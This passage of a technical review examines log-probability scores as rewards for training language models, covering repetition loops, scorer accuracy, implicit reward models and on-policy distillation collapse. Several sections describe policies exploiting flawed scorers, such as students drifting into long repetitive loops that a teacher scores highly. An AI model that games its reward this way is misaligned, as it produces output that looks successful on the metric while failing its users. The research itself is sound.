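$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g(y)] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}\big(g(y),\, \log p(y)\big)$$

Quality rises while better responses tend to have higher log-probabilities, and falls when they tend to have lower ones. Only judgements of actual responses can show which is the case. The covariance between quality and log-probability depends on the responses the policy writes at that stage of training, so a scorer that ranks the starting model's responses well may rank later ones badly.

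## Tests on fixed texts: do likelihood scores agree with human judgement?

Training on likelihood helps only if better responses tend to have higher log-probabilities. The easiest way to check is to score texts that already exist. Researchers take pairs of responses in which a person has picked the better one and count how often that response gets the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. If people gave ratings instead, researchers correlate the ratings with the scores, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

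### The most likely text is not what people write

The early evidence concerned repetition. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) trained a 16-layer language model on the usual likelihood objective and had it continue passages by greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step. On average, 43% of the n-grams (short runs of consecutive tokens) in these continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The model's single-word predictions on human text were also repetitive. Its top guess for the next word had appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word. Welleck and colleagues blamed the likelihood objective, and they reduced the repetition by adding a training term that lowers the probability of repeated tokens.

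In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) looked for more likely text using beam search, which keeps several of the most likely unfinished texts at each step instead of one. With GPT-2 it produced loops, such as the name of one Mexican university over and over. Each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable, even when the phrase was chosen at random. When the search kept 64 or more candidates, the two GPT-2 models they tested stopped without writing anything, as expected when log-probabilities are summed. Text sampled from the model's full distribution was instead less likely than human text and often incoherent.

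Human writing therefore lay somewhere in the middle of the probability range. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) confirmed this with human ratings, which rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) found that high-quality text tends to have a log-probability close to the average for the model's own samples.

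These findings are from old models, and much of the repetition has since gone. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports little looping in several instruction-tuned models, which fits earlier evidence that larger models and better training data reduce it. The problem returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Pipis and colleagues tested these models on competition mathematics problems and counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, which makes sampling favour the likeliest tokens, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses and one with 32 billion in 37%. Under greedy decoding, another small distilled model looped in 30% of responses, compared with only 4% for its teacher.

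The gap between student and teacher suggests that imperfect learning is the cause. Suppose the teacher takes a useful next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the student hasn't learned which of five possible steps is the useful one, it splits the 70% evenly and gives each step 14%, so restating, at 30%, becomes its most likely move. A scorer with this weakness would score repetition highest, even though useful steps were more common in its training text.

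Loops can also depend on very few tokens. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) found repetition loops in 26.6% of one model's texts under greedy decoding and 5.9% under sampling. Replacing two tokens near the start of each loop cut these rates to 10.8% and 0.7%. Such loops are uncommon in services built on frontier models, but *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents one in a coding tool that ran Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Likelihood and quality in newer models

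Even with fewer loops, likelihood can be a poor guide to quality. In *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026), human ratings of 300 texts had a rank correlation of only 0.097 with estimated machine probability, too weak to distinguish from chance. Beam-search text got the lowest mean rating, 2.00 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for human text.

Fiction is a hard case for a likelihood score. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models the opening of a published story and compared the author's next sentence with one the model wrote. The author's sentence had two to four times the surprisal (minus the log-probability) per token. Instruction tuning usually widened this gap, so a chat model may be a worse scorer of fiction than its base model. The gap was about as large for news and essays.

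Sui then scored quality with a reward model trained on expert preferences. More surprising sentences scored slightly higher, with average rank correlations of 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model text. In about a third of the model-dataset pairs, quality peaked at a high but not extreme level of surprise. The correlations are tiny, and a model rather than a person judged quality, but the results don't support a reward that always favours the likelier sentence.

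Training on human preferences creates a trade-off of its own. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, start from the ideal policy for a reward $r$ with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, for which

$$\log \pi^{*}(y) = \log q(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

where $q$ is the starting model. In a large sample of the policy's responses, the average of the left-hand side is almost fixed, because it is close to minus the policy's entropy. If the average reward of one sample is higher than that of another, its average log-probability under the starting model must therefore be lower. With $\beta = 0.5$, a sample whose mean reward is 1 higher has a mean log-probability about 2 lower. Tan and colleagues observed this trade-off in open models. It applies to averages over large samples and does not imply that the less likely of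 two responses is usually better. They also found cases of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend among groups differs from the trend among individuals.

### Scoring a response by what the user might say next

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of scoring methods. They tested plain log-probability and their follow-up score, which compares the likelihood of thirty approving user remarks with that of thirty disapproving ones, on eight sets of paired responses and four sets of rated ones. Ratings in such benchmarks typically come from either people or GPT-4, so the tests do not measure agreement with human judgement alone.

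| Scorer | Correct choices, mean over pair benchmarks | Correlation, mean over rating benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log-probability, Llama 3 8B | 56.3% | 0.11 |
| Plain log-probability, Qwen2 7B | 56.7% | 0.11 |
| Follow-up score, Llama 3 8B | 66.4% | 0.43 |
| Follow-up score, Qwen2 7B | 63.6% | 0.32 |
| Follow-up score, Llama 3 8B trained on feedback | 71.0% | 0.58 |
| PairRM, trained reward model | 65.5% | not tested |
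| Starling, trained reward model | 69.3% | 0.49 |
| ArmoRM, trained reward model | 76.3% (seven sets) | 0.50 |

On average, plain log-probability was barely more accurate than guessing, but its accuracy varied widely. With Llama 3, the right response had the higher log-probability in 86% of the easy chat pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but in only 44% of the hard ones. On the largest set the figure was 43%, so choosing the less likely response would have been right more often.

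The follow-up score's ten-point advantage is also uneven, at 26 points on one set but only about one point on each of two others. ArmoRM, which was trained on about a million annotated pairs, still scored much higher. ArmoRM's average excludes one set it had trained on, and the untrained follow-up score averages 67.5% on the other seven.

The results depend heavily on the choice of remarks. Used alone, the complaint "What are you trying to say?" identified the better response in 66.6% of pairs, as often as all sixty remarks together, although it tracked the ratings less closely. Most other single remarks did much worse, and a developer without labelled pairs could not tell which one to use.

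Zhang and colleagues trained the scorer on 100,000 written comments about responses, after GPT-3.5-Turbo had reworded the comments to sound like a user talking. This raised accuracy to 71.0% for Llama 3 and 70.0% for Qwen2. The trained version is no longer an off-the-shelf scorer, because the comments contain judgements about quality, even though they are not preference labels.

The score was better at ranking chatbots than single responses. Averaged over 865 responses from each of 30 chatbots, the untrained Llama 3 score had a correlation of 0.90 with users' ratings. On 8,000 responses written by Llama 3 itself, the score's correlation with GPT-4o's ratings was only 0.35. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual scores, and strong and weak chatbots are also easier to tell apart than two responses from the same model, which is the comparison fine-tuning depends on.

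Zhang and colleagues tested whether the score was still useful there by using it to train Llama 3. The model wrote several responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a preference pair. They then trained it on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one without a separate reinforcement-learning loop. They measured the result on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model. Llama 3's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the advantage of longer answers, rose from 28.72% to 33.17%.

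Qwen2, trained in the same way, fell from 29.74% to 28.78%. Llama 3 improved on this benchmark but slipped overall on a second one, which rates twelve qualities separately. Its answers became more insightful, but their conciseness score dropped from 3.69 to 3.23 out of 5 and the overall average fell from 3.76 to 3.72. AI judges gave all of these scores, and they may favour low-perplexity text.

### Scoring a response under two opposite prompts

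Liu and colleagues tested how well their contrastive score picks the better of two responses. The score compares each response's probability under a positive and a negative prompt. In the main safety experiments, the two prompts differed only in a label before the reply, used to request a "law-abiding, ethical, inoffensive" response or an "illegal, unethical, toxic" one. The scorers were Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

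On an existing set of safety-related pairs, this score agreed with the human labels 51.0% of the time for the smaller model and 53.6% for the larger one, which is close to guessing. On pairs that the models had written themselves, agreement rose to 79.4% and 80.4%. When the same models were asked to state in words which of their own responses was better, agreement was only 56.8% and 60.6%. A 70-billion-parameter model reached only 66.2% with that method.

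Liu and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the texts in a pair differ. Two responses from the same model have a similar style and differ mainly in the quality that the prompts describe. Texts from different writers also differ in vocabulary, dialect and length, any of which may make a text more probable under one prompt than the other for reasons unrelated to safety.

The high accuracy may have a second source. In the self-written pairs, the model had produced one response under the positive prompt and the other under the negative prompt, the same two prompts that the score compares. For such pairs, the average score $R$ in favour of the positive prompt's response is

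$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathrm{KL}(p_+\,\|\,p_-) + \mathrm{KL}(p_-\,\|\,p_+)$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the scorer's distributions under the two prompts. This sum is never negative, so the score would tend to pick the positive prompt's response even if both responses were equally good. Part of the 80% may therefore come from recognising which prompt produced which text, combined with the fact that the positive prompt usually produces safer text. That isn't the whole explanation, however. When Liu and colleagues generated both responses from the same prompt, GPT-4 still favoured the response with the higher score more often as the score difference grew.

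They then trained the models with a version of DPO in which a larger score difference requires a wider separation between the two responses. GPT-4 compared the trained 7-billion-parameter model with the starting model on safety questions. It preferred the trained model in 55% of cases, preferred the starting model in 8%, and rated the rest as ties. For helpfulness, the figures were 46% and 15%. The method won 40% of comparisons and lost 38% against a model trained by reinforcement learning on human labels.

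The score helped, but most of this improvement probably came from using contrasting prompts to make the pairs. The full method won 53% and lost 24% against a version that drew both responses from the same prompt. It won 30% and lost 17% against a version that kept the contrasting prompts but dropped the score.

### Training the log-probabilities to act as a reward

The scorers discussed so far were trained only to predict text. Razin and colleagues tested whether training on preferences could turn log-probabilities into a good reward. They built two reward models from each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and trained both on the same preference pairs with the same loss. The *explicit* reward model added a scoring head, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's hidden representation of the prompt $x$ and response $y$. The *implicit* reward model added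 nothing to the network and used $\beta\log\big(p(y \mid x)/p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ as its reward, where $p$ is the model being trained and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its frozen starting version.

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat pairs from the same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
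| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New mathematics pairs from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit model, which uses log-probabilities, did worse when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same, and about as well or better when the subject changed.

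Razin and colleagues isolated the wording problem in a smaller experiment. They trained both kinds of model to prefer replies that agree with a statement over replies that disagree, using four handwritten examples of each type of reply. Both models ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit model was still perfect, while the implicit model was right about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so the training had reversed the ranking on the new wording rather than just failing to carry over to it.

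They attribute this to tokens competing for probability. Suppose a model begins its reply with "Yes" with probability 0.5, "Sure" with 0.4 and "No" with 0.1. A training step that favours "Yes" over "No" might raise the logit of "Yes" by 0.1 and lower that of "No" by the same amount. The log-probability of "Yes" then rises by about 0.06, but that of "Sure" falls by about 0.04, although the two words mean the same here. An explicit reward model avoids this competition because its score depends on the hidden representation, which is similar for replies with similar meanings.

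Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for one-token replies, assuming that the hidden representations stay fixed. Training then changes the implicit reward of all unseen replies to a prompt by the same amount, so the model cannot learn to rank them. An explicit reward model can learn to rank them if its representations separate good replies from bad ones. The predicted weakness still appeared in experiments where the representations could change.

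They also ruled out three other explanations for the gap. They proved that an implicit model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, which may be harder. They then trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model recognised 99.3% of new examples correctly but could not produce any valid routes. Explicit models ignore the representations of unfinished responses, which might mislead implicit models, but training explicit models on those representations as well did not account for the gap. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward did not account for it either.

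Using the probability of a verdict on the response as the reward avoids the problem, because the response then doesn't compete with its paraphrases for probability. Razin and colleagues also trained models to answer whether a response was good and used the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. Their main findings about explicit reward models held for these models too.

### What subtracting a baseline removes

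The contrastive score compares a response's log-probability under two prompts, and the implicit reward compares it under two models. In both scores, the subtraction cancels the advantage of common phrases, the penalty for rare names and much of the penalty for length. If a response gains 100 tokens that each have a log-probability of −0.2 under both prompts or both models, its plain log-probability falls by 20 but the difference stays the same.

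Length can still affect the score. If the tokens of a careful, formal reply have log-probabilities that are 0.02 higher on average under the positive prompt, then 200 such tokens add 4 to the score and 400 add 8. Dividing the score by length would remove that advantage, but a single decisive sentence would then count for less in a long response.

Subtraction leaves every other difference between the two cases, whether or not it relates to quality. For example, Sui measured both plain surprise in stories and how much the preceding story raises the log-probability of the next sentence, which removes the sentence's general fluency. Sentences that the story made more predictable scored slightly lower on quality, with average correlations of −0.11 for human text and −0.08 for model text. In fiction, a sentence that fits well with what came before can be a cliché, and subtracting general fluency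 does not correct for that.

The follow-up score also needs the subtraction, even though it scores the user's remarks and not the response. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the approving or only the disapproving remarks, the untrained Llama 3 scorer's accuracy fell from 66.4% to between 54% and 58%, about the same as plain log-probability. This is probably because some responses make both praise and complaint more likely, an effect that the subtraction cancels.

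### Ranking given texts and searching for high scores

A scorer's accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor guide to its value in training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, PairRM and the untrained follow-up score had nearly the same average accuracy, 65.5% and 66.4%. When each was used to select training pairs for Llama 3 from the same prompts, the model trained with PairRM had a win rate of 35.9%, and the model trained with the follow-up score had 32.6%. Even this was a mild test, because the scorers were only used to select among responses the starting model had already written.

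Reinforcement learning goes further, since the policy keeps changing in whatever direction raises the score. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a meaningless phrase to which the scorer gives its highest score. A test with 1,000 pairs of responses has about an 82% chance of containing no such response, and one or two would hardly change the measured accuracy. A policy that samples 10,000 responses has about a 63% chance of producing at least one, and each update on such a response makes the phrase more common.

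Holtzman and colleagues note that language models generally give well-formed text high scores, so a test on ordinary passages could make likelihood look like a reasonable measure of quality. In the GPT-2 experiments, the loops and empty responses appeared only in searches for the highest-scoring text.

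## Training experiments with a frozen model scoring whole responses

Most experiments that train a policy on a frozen model's log-probabilities use on-policy distillation, in which the policy (the student) generates responses and the frozen model (the teacher) scores each token.

### The student writes and the teacher scores

Earlier kinds of distillation trained the student on the teacher's own text. Once training is over, however, the student has to continue text that it wrote itself, including mistakes the teacher would not have made. On-policy distillation trains it on exactly that text. In each round, the student answers a batch of prompts, and each token it wrote gets this weight in the update:

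$$A_t = \log p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $p_T$ is the teacher and $\pi$ the student. The average weight is minus the reverse KL divergence, so it is negative unless the two models agree. In the earlier example, a token with a probability of 0.6 under the teacher and 0.3 under the student had a weight of +0.69. If there is only one other possible token, that other token's weight is −0.56, and the average over tokens sampled from the student is −0.18. Cui and colleagues point out that when most weights are negative, training mainly lowers the probabilities of the tokens the student writes, some more than others.

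The method goes back to two papers. In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained students on their own text with reverse KL. They noticed that small students sometimes produced repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly, and they countered this by drawing training text from a mixture of the teacher and the student. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) introduced GKD, a more general version that lets developers choose the divergence and how much of the training text comes from the student.

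### Giving the teacher a prompt that the student lacks

A teacher doesn't have to be a bigger model. Ye and colleagues mostly used a copy of the student as the teacher. The copy's only advantage was extra text, either an expert-style system prompt or a list of lessons that a model had drawn from its own attempts at similar problems. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) calls this on-policy self-distillation when the teacher and student are the same model and differ only in context.

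| Student and task | No extra text | Extra text in the prompt | Trained on the teacher's text | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical questions | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety classification | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 75.0% | 77.6% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, a grid-navigation game | 6.3% | 20.2% | 22.9% | 26.5% |

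After only 50 training steps, the students did better without the extra text than the original models did with it. A perfect copy of the teacher would have only matched the second column of figures, so some of the gain must have another source. Perhaps the students concentrated on the teacher's more likely answers. Most of the gain over the untrained model doesn't depend on where the training text comes from, since training on the teacher's own text produced much of it too.

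A model ranks responses better when its context includes a correct solution. In *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B score a fixed set of its own programs by mean log-probability and varied only the context. Without extra context, it ranked the better program of a pair first in 13% of cases. This rose to 32% when the context included a correct solution to the same problem, and to 40% when it also included a failed attempt. A failed attempt alone barely helped. Only the differences between contexts are informative, because 57% of the problems had no correct program in the set, which lowers the average and makes all three figures look worse than guessing.

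Yu and colleagues then trained with a teacher that saw two successful attempts and one failure. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest programming problems, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 28.8% to 57.0%. An earlier method, which gives the teacher feedback such as compiler errors, reached 48.8%. On the 2025 AIME, a US school mathematics competition where the only feedback was whether the answer was right, the earlier method lowered accuracy from 17.9% to 7.8%, while the new method raised it to 25.4%. A program has to check which attempts succeeded, so these teachers get information about correctness that a frozen scorer with an ordinary task prompt does not have.

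### One successful run and one collapse

Cui and colleagues compared two pairs of models in detail. Both students trained on mathematics problems for 100 rounds, each with 32 prompts and eight responses per prompt. Training included a very weak KL penalty for diverging from the starting student.

In the first pair, the student was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, and the teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics. In the second, the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without chat training, and the teacher was the larger chat model Qwen3-4B. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had already reported trouble with this pair in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. Cui and colleagues tested all the models on the 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026.

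| Model | Accuracy | Mean length in tokens | Reached the length limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL teacher | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after training | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

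The first student nearly matched its teacher. The second student's accuracy also rose, and its training loss settled as smoothly as the first student's. But almost every response ran on until the program cut it off, and more than a third were severely repetitive, faults that the teacher's own responses almost never had. A developer who watched only accuracy and training loss would have missed these faults and seen a modest success.

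Cui and colleagues tested whether the successful student had learned to solve new problems by drawing 256 responses per problem from it before and after training. With one attempt per problem, the trained student did far better, but its lead shrank with more attempts and was gone by 256. For each problem that only the trained student had solved, they drew another 768 responses from the starting student and read the candidate solutions by hand. After these checks, no problem remained that only the trained student had solved. Sometimes the starting student solved the problem with more attempts, and sometimes the automatic checker had missed a valid solution. In one case, the trained student had reached the right number by invalid reasoning.

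The starting student solved 73 of the 90 problems at least once, and the trained student solved 65. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because only the starting student received extra attempts. Despite a determined search, the audit found no newly solvable problem, but this does not prove that none exists. A second successful teacher, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, gave the same result.

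The practical gain was still large. With the JustRL teacher, the success rate rose on 90.6% of the problems that the student could already solve before training, and the student became reliable on some that it had solved only rarely. This resembles the sharpening that Huang and colleagues describe, except that the teacher's scores influence which responses become common.

On programming problems, a distilled student can outperform its teacher. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, Yu and colleagues raised Qwen3-4B's score on LiveCodeBench from 28.8% to 60.9%, while the teacher scored 46.8%. The share of problems that the student solved at least once in eight attempts also rose, from 49.4% to 67.3%. Eight attempts are far too few to tell whether the student could have solved the additional problems before distillation with more attempts.

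### What the teachers scored highly before training

The collapse was visible before training. Cui and colleagues took responses from each starting student and sorted them into ten equal groups by their mean weight $A_t$. With the JustRL teacher, the higher groups contained more correct answers and shorter solutions. With Qwen3-4B, even the highest groups contained almost no correct answers, and their responses were longer, more repetitive and more likely to hit the length limit. One response in the top group was little more than "T 10" repeated 2,043 times. The same thing happened with stronger Qwen3 teachers of 8 and 30 billion parameters.

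A likely reason is that loops are easy to predict, so both models' log-probabilities approach zero, and so does the difference between them. Ordinary text still gets negative weights. Suppose an ordinary response has an average weight of −0.3 per token, while a looping one has 100 tokens at −1 followed by 8,000 at −0.001. The looping response's average is −0.013, which is much higher, so training lowers the probability of ordinary text and leaves the loop almost unchanged. The teacher would rarely start such a loop, but its probabilities give the student little training signal to stop once in one.

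JustRL's scores worked so much better because the weight in that pair starts as the difference between the log-probabilities of a model after and before reinforcement learning on mathematics. This difference is positive for whatever the earlier training made more likely, which was mostly correct solutions. Li and colleagues then swapped the two models, making JustRL the student and its own earlier version the teacher, which reverses the sign of every initial weight. The student lost almost all the accuracy it had gained from reinforcement learning.

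The next experiment used a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same DeepSeek family. This teacher scored slightly higher than the JustRL student on the benchmarks, yet training with it lowered the student's scores to about the same level as training with the weak teacher had. A teacher's own test score therefore does not reliably predict what its log-probabilities will reinforce.

### Masking and warm-up

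Cui and colleagues tested two ways to prevent the collapse. The first, masking, sets the loss to zero for any response that reaches the length limit and leaves the teacher, prompts and optimiser unchanged. The masked run at first developed much like the original, but the student recovered as masking removed the growing number of bad responses from the updates. Average accuracy on four sets of competition problems was 13.24%, compared with 10.16% without masking, even though only about 10% of responses still contributed to training.

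With the 30-billion-parameter teacher, masking raised the average from 10.49% to 13.07%. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, it raised the average only from 10.41% to 10.92%, and scores fell on two of the four sets. Masking by length can also miss bad responses. One of the high-scoring responses that Cui and colleagues print repeats a meaningless string more than 2,000 times but stops by itself at 6,465 tokens, below the limit of 8,192, so masking would have left it in.

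The second remedy, supervised warm-up, trains the student on the teacher's solutions before distillation. Li and colleagues used 200,000 solutions. When Cui and colleagues started distillation from that student, it never collapsed, and its average accuracy reached 16.38%, 6.22 points higher than in the original run. This gain does not isolate the effect of avoiding the collapse, because the warmed-up student was already better at mathematics when distillation started.

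According to *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), studies of on-policy distillation typically start from a student that has had some supervised warm-up. The method may therefore succeed less often than these studies report when the student writes very differently from its teacher.

### Competing explanations for the collapse

Cui and colleagues blame a biased reward, while Li and colleagues blame the distance between the two models' distributions. Li and colleagues measure this distance by counting how many of the 16 most likely next tokens the two models share. In a successful run the overlap grew from about 72% to more than 91%, while in a failing run it stayed flat. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers of broadly similar ability. The teacher with more initial overlap produced the better student, and the other student's performance never caught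 up, even after its overlap did.

Warm-up can't separate these explanations, because it both brings the student closer to the teacher and removes most of the loops. Masking is more informative because it left the starting student and the teacher unchanged. The initial gap was the same, yet the student recovered, so a large gap is not enough to cause a lasting collapse. The gap may still be why the reward is biased, since the teacher has to score text unlike anything it would write, and the masked student finished three points behind the warmed-up one.

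The biased-reward explanation does not fit another failure well. Li and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to teach the 1.5-billion-parameter one, and the student did not improve at all. Yet this teacher's scores were no worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than those of the successful JustRL teacher. For a randomly chosen correct response and a randomly chosen incorrect one, the failing teacher gave the correct one the higher mean weight 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the JustRL teacher.

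But this student stalled, whereas the Qwen student filled its responses with loops. Li and colleagues suspect that the pushes on individual tokens largely cancelled out. They infer this from large weights and small updates, but did not test it directly. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) also attributes failures to vanishing learning signals. This student's stall and the Qwen student's collapse probably need separate explanations.

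A third possible cause is the approximation that Agrawal and colleagues criticise, in which each token's update ignores the weights of later tokens. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gives a biased estimate of the reverse-KL gradient. Counting the later weights removes the bias but makes the estimate much noisier. If responses double in length, its worst-case variance can grow sixteenfold, compared with fourfold for the approximation. In a toy environment, counting all the later weights made the policy drift instead of moving steadily to its target.

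An exact update might not have prevented the loops. In the invented example above, the loop's weights add up to −108, while an ordinary response of 3,000 tokens at −0.3 each totals −900, so counting the later tokens would have favoured the loop even more strongly at the start of training. Fu and colleagues also observed a student that had fallen into a loop while the teacher still gave the repeated tokens probabilities close to the student's own. This supports the idea that the scores themselves cause the loops.

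Another weakness of the approximation is that each update uses only the one token the student generated. Fu and colleagues instead compared the two models over the teacher's most likely tokens at each position. Ordinary distillation raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 28.2% to 36.4%, while the broader comparison raised it to 41.7%.

Most of that difference came from formatting markers that the two models split into different tokens. The student lost reward for markers that the teacher would have split differently. Ignoring those tokens raised ordinary distillation to 40.7%. The remaining difference of about one point is hard to distinguish from noise, since two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each. In the JustRL pair, where teacher and student use the same tokens, Li and colleagues found that scoring one token per position worked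 about as well as comparing 4, 16 or 64.

The biased reward is the best of the three explanations for the Qwen collapse. Before training began, it predicted which responses would become more common, and removing many of those responses reversed the damage.

### Long responses and uncertain teachers

Even a good teacher becomes less useful as the student's text gets longer. Li and colleagues cut off a student's long solutions at various points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, found a similar decline when a 32-billion-parameter teacher took over from a 1.5-billion-parameter student. The teacher's next-token predictions also became less confident, although they stayed much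 more confident when it continued its own text.

These tests measure whether a teacher can rescue a solution, which differs from whether it can score one. The student may have made a fatal mistake long before the teacher took over, and a teacher could recognise a bad step without being able to undo it. Still, training results point the same way. When Li and colleagues varied the maximum response length, 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. Training became unstable late in the run at 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, and at 15,000 the instability began at the ends of responses and spread towards the beginning.

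Liu and colleagues argue that when a teacher's predictions are uncertain, it gives nearly the same log-probability to every plausible token, so its scores no longer distinguish between them. They add a bonus for tokens after which the teacher's predictions become more confident. For a 7-billion-parameter student, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics and programming benchmarks by 2.57 points. However, this bonus can also favor repetition, because a teacher's predictions are very confident when text is looping. Teacher uncertainty also does not seem to explain the Qwen collapse, because the student began with short responses and drifted into overly predictable text.

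*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared a confident teacher with an uncertain one in a toy experiment with 80 options in place of a vocabulary. Both teachers favoured five of the options, the confident one strongly and the uncertain one only mildly. The student sampled from its own ten most likely options, and each update raised or lowered the probability of the sampled option by the usual weight. The student's top choice changed an average of 7.3 times during training with the confident teacher and 84.0 times with the uncertain one, under which it never settled.

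Part of this instability may come from the limit of ten options. If those ten hold only half of the teacher's probability, the average weight cannot exceed $\log 0.5$, or −0.69, however well the student does. The updates therefore keep pushing options down, out of the top ten. A real student can spread its probability over as many tokens as the teacher does.

However, Jin and colleagues found a related effect in real models. When Qwen3-8B solved AIME problems, 18.5% of its tokens came at points of high uncertainty, compared with 6.8% for a student distilled from it, so the student was more certain than its teacher. Adding a forward-KL term wherever the teacher was uncertain preserved more variety and raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, by 1.37 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter student and 5.05 points for a 4-billion-parameter one.

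Nearly all of this evidence about failures comes from competition mathematics and from students with at most about 7 billion parameters. Cui and colleagues used students with fewer than 2 billion, and leave open whether their findings hold for larger models or other tasks. Failures are also easy to notice in mathematics, because a program can check the final number. In essays or advice, training could amplify a teacher's milder bias, such as a preference for padding, without any accuracy figure to reveal it.

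### Using the difference between two small models

The initial weights in the JustRL pair happened to provide a comparison between a tuned model and its untuned version. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses that comparison deliberately and keeps both models frozen. The two scorers were GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters. One had learned from preference pairs to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and the other had not. Zhou and colleagues trained two larger models by reinforcement learning, using the tuned model's log-probability minus the untuned model's as the reward. They used a separate classifier as the gold standard for how positive each review was. The larger models ended with higher gold scores than the tuned GPT-2.

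Because the reward is a sum over tokens, the program can split it across the response. Giving rewards every five tokens led to faster training and higher gold scores than giving a single reward at the end, since it was easier to attribute each reward to a particular part of the review. The paper presents these results as preliminary, and the task is easy. The same classifier had supplied the preference labels for GPT-2, so the experiment shows that the difference can transfer a known preference to a larger model, but not whether it can identify good writing without such labels.

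Most of the paper uses the difference, without any training, to guide a search while a large model writes. Using beam search to find Llama 3 8B's own most likely response changed its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 22.9% to 21.9%. A search guided by the difference between a tuned 7-billion-parameter model and its untuned version raised it to 27.2%, although the tuned model's own win rate was only 13.2%. An AI judge made these comparisons, but the results suggest that the tuned pair carried information about preferences that the large model's own likelihood did not.

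### Sampling in proportion to likelihood

All of these methods still depend on which responses the student happens to write. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, use a training objective that can also learn from responses found elsewhere. It comes from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce each outcome with a probability proportional to its reward. In its simplest form, the loss for one response is

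$$\big(\log Z + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log R(y)\big)^2$$

where $R$ is the reward and $Z$ is a learned constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reward is the frozen scorer's probability for the response, the ideal policy is a copy of the scorer, as in on-policy distillation. The difference is that the loss is zero for every response once the policy is right, whoever wrote it. A program can therefore store rare, high-scoring responses and train on them again.

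Hu and colleagues raise the scorer's probability for a whole response to the power $1/T$, with $T$ below 1, to favour more likely text without always writing the single most likely response. Lowering the sampling temperature one token at a time has a different effect. In the earlier example, "The" is the more likely first word, at 0.6 against 0.4 for "A", but the most likely complete response starts with "A". At $T = 0.5$, token-by-token sampling starts with "A" 31% of the time, while a policy that applies the same power to whole responses does so about 78% of the time.

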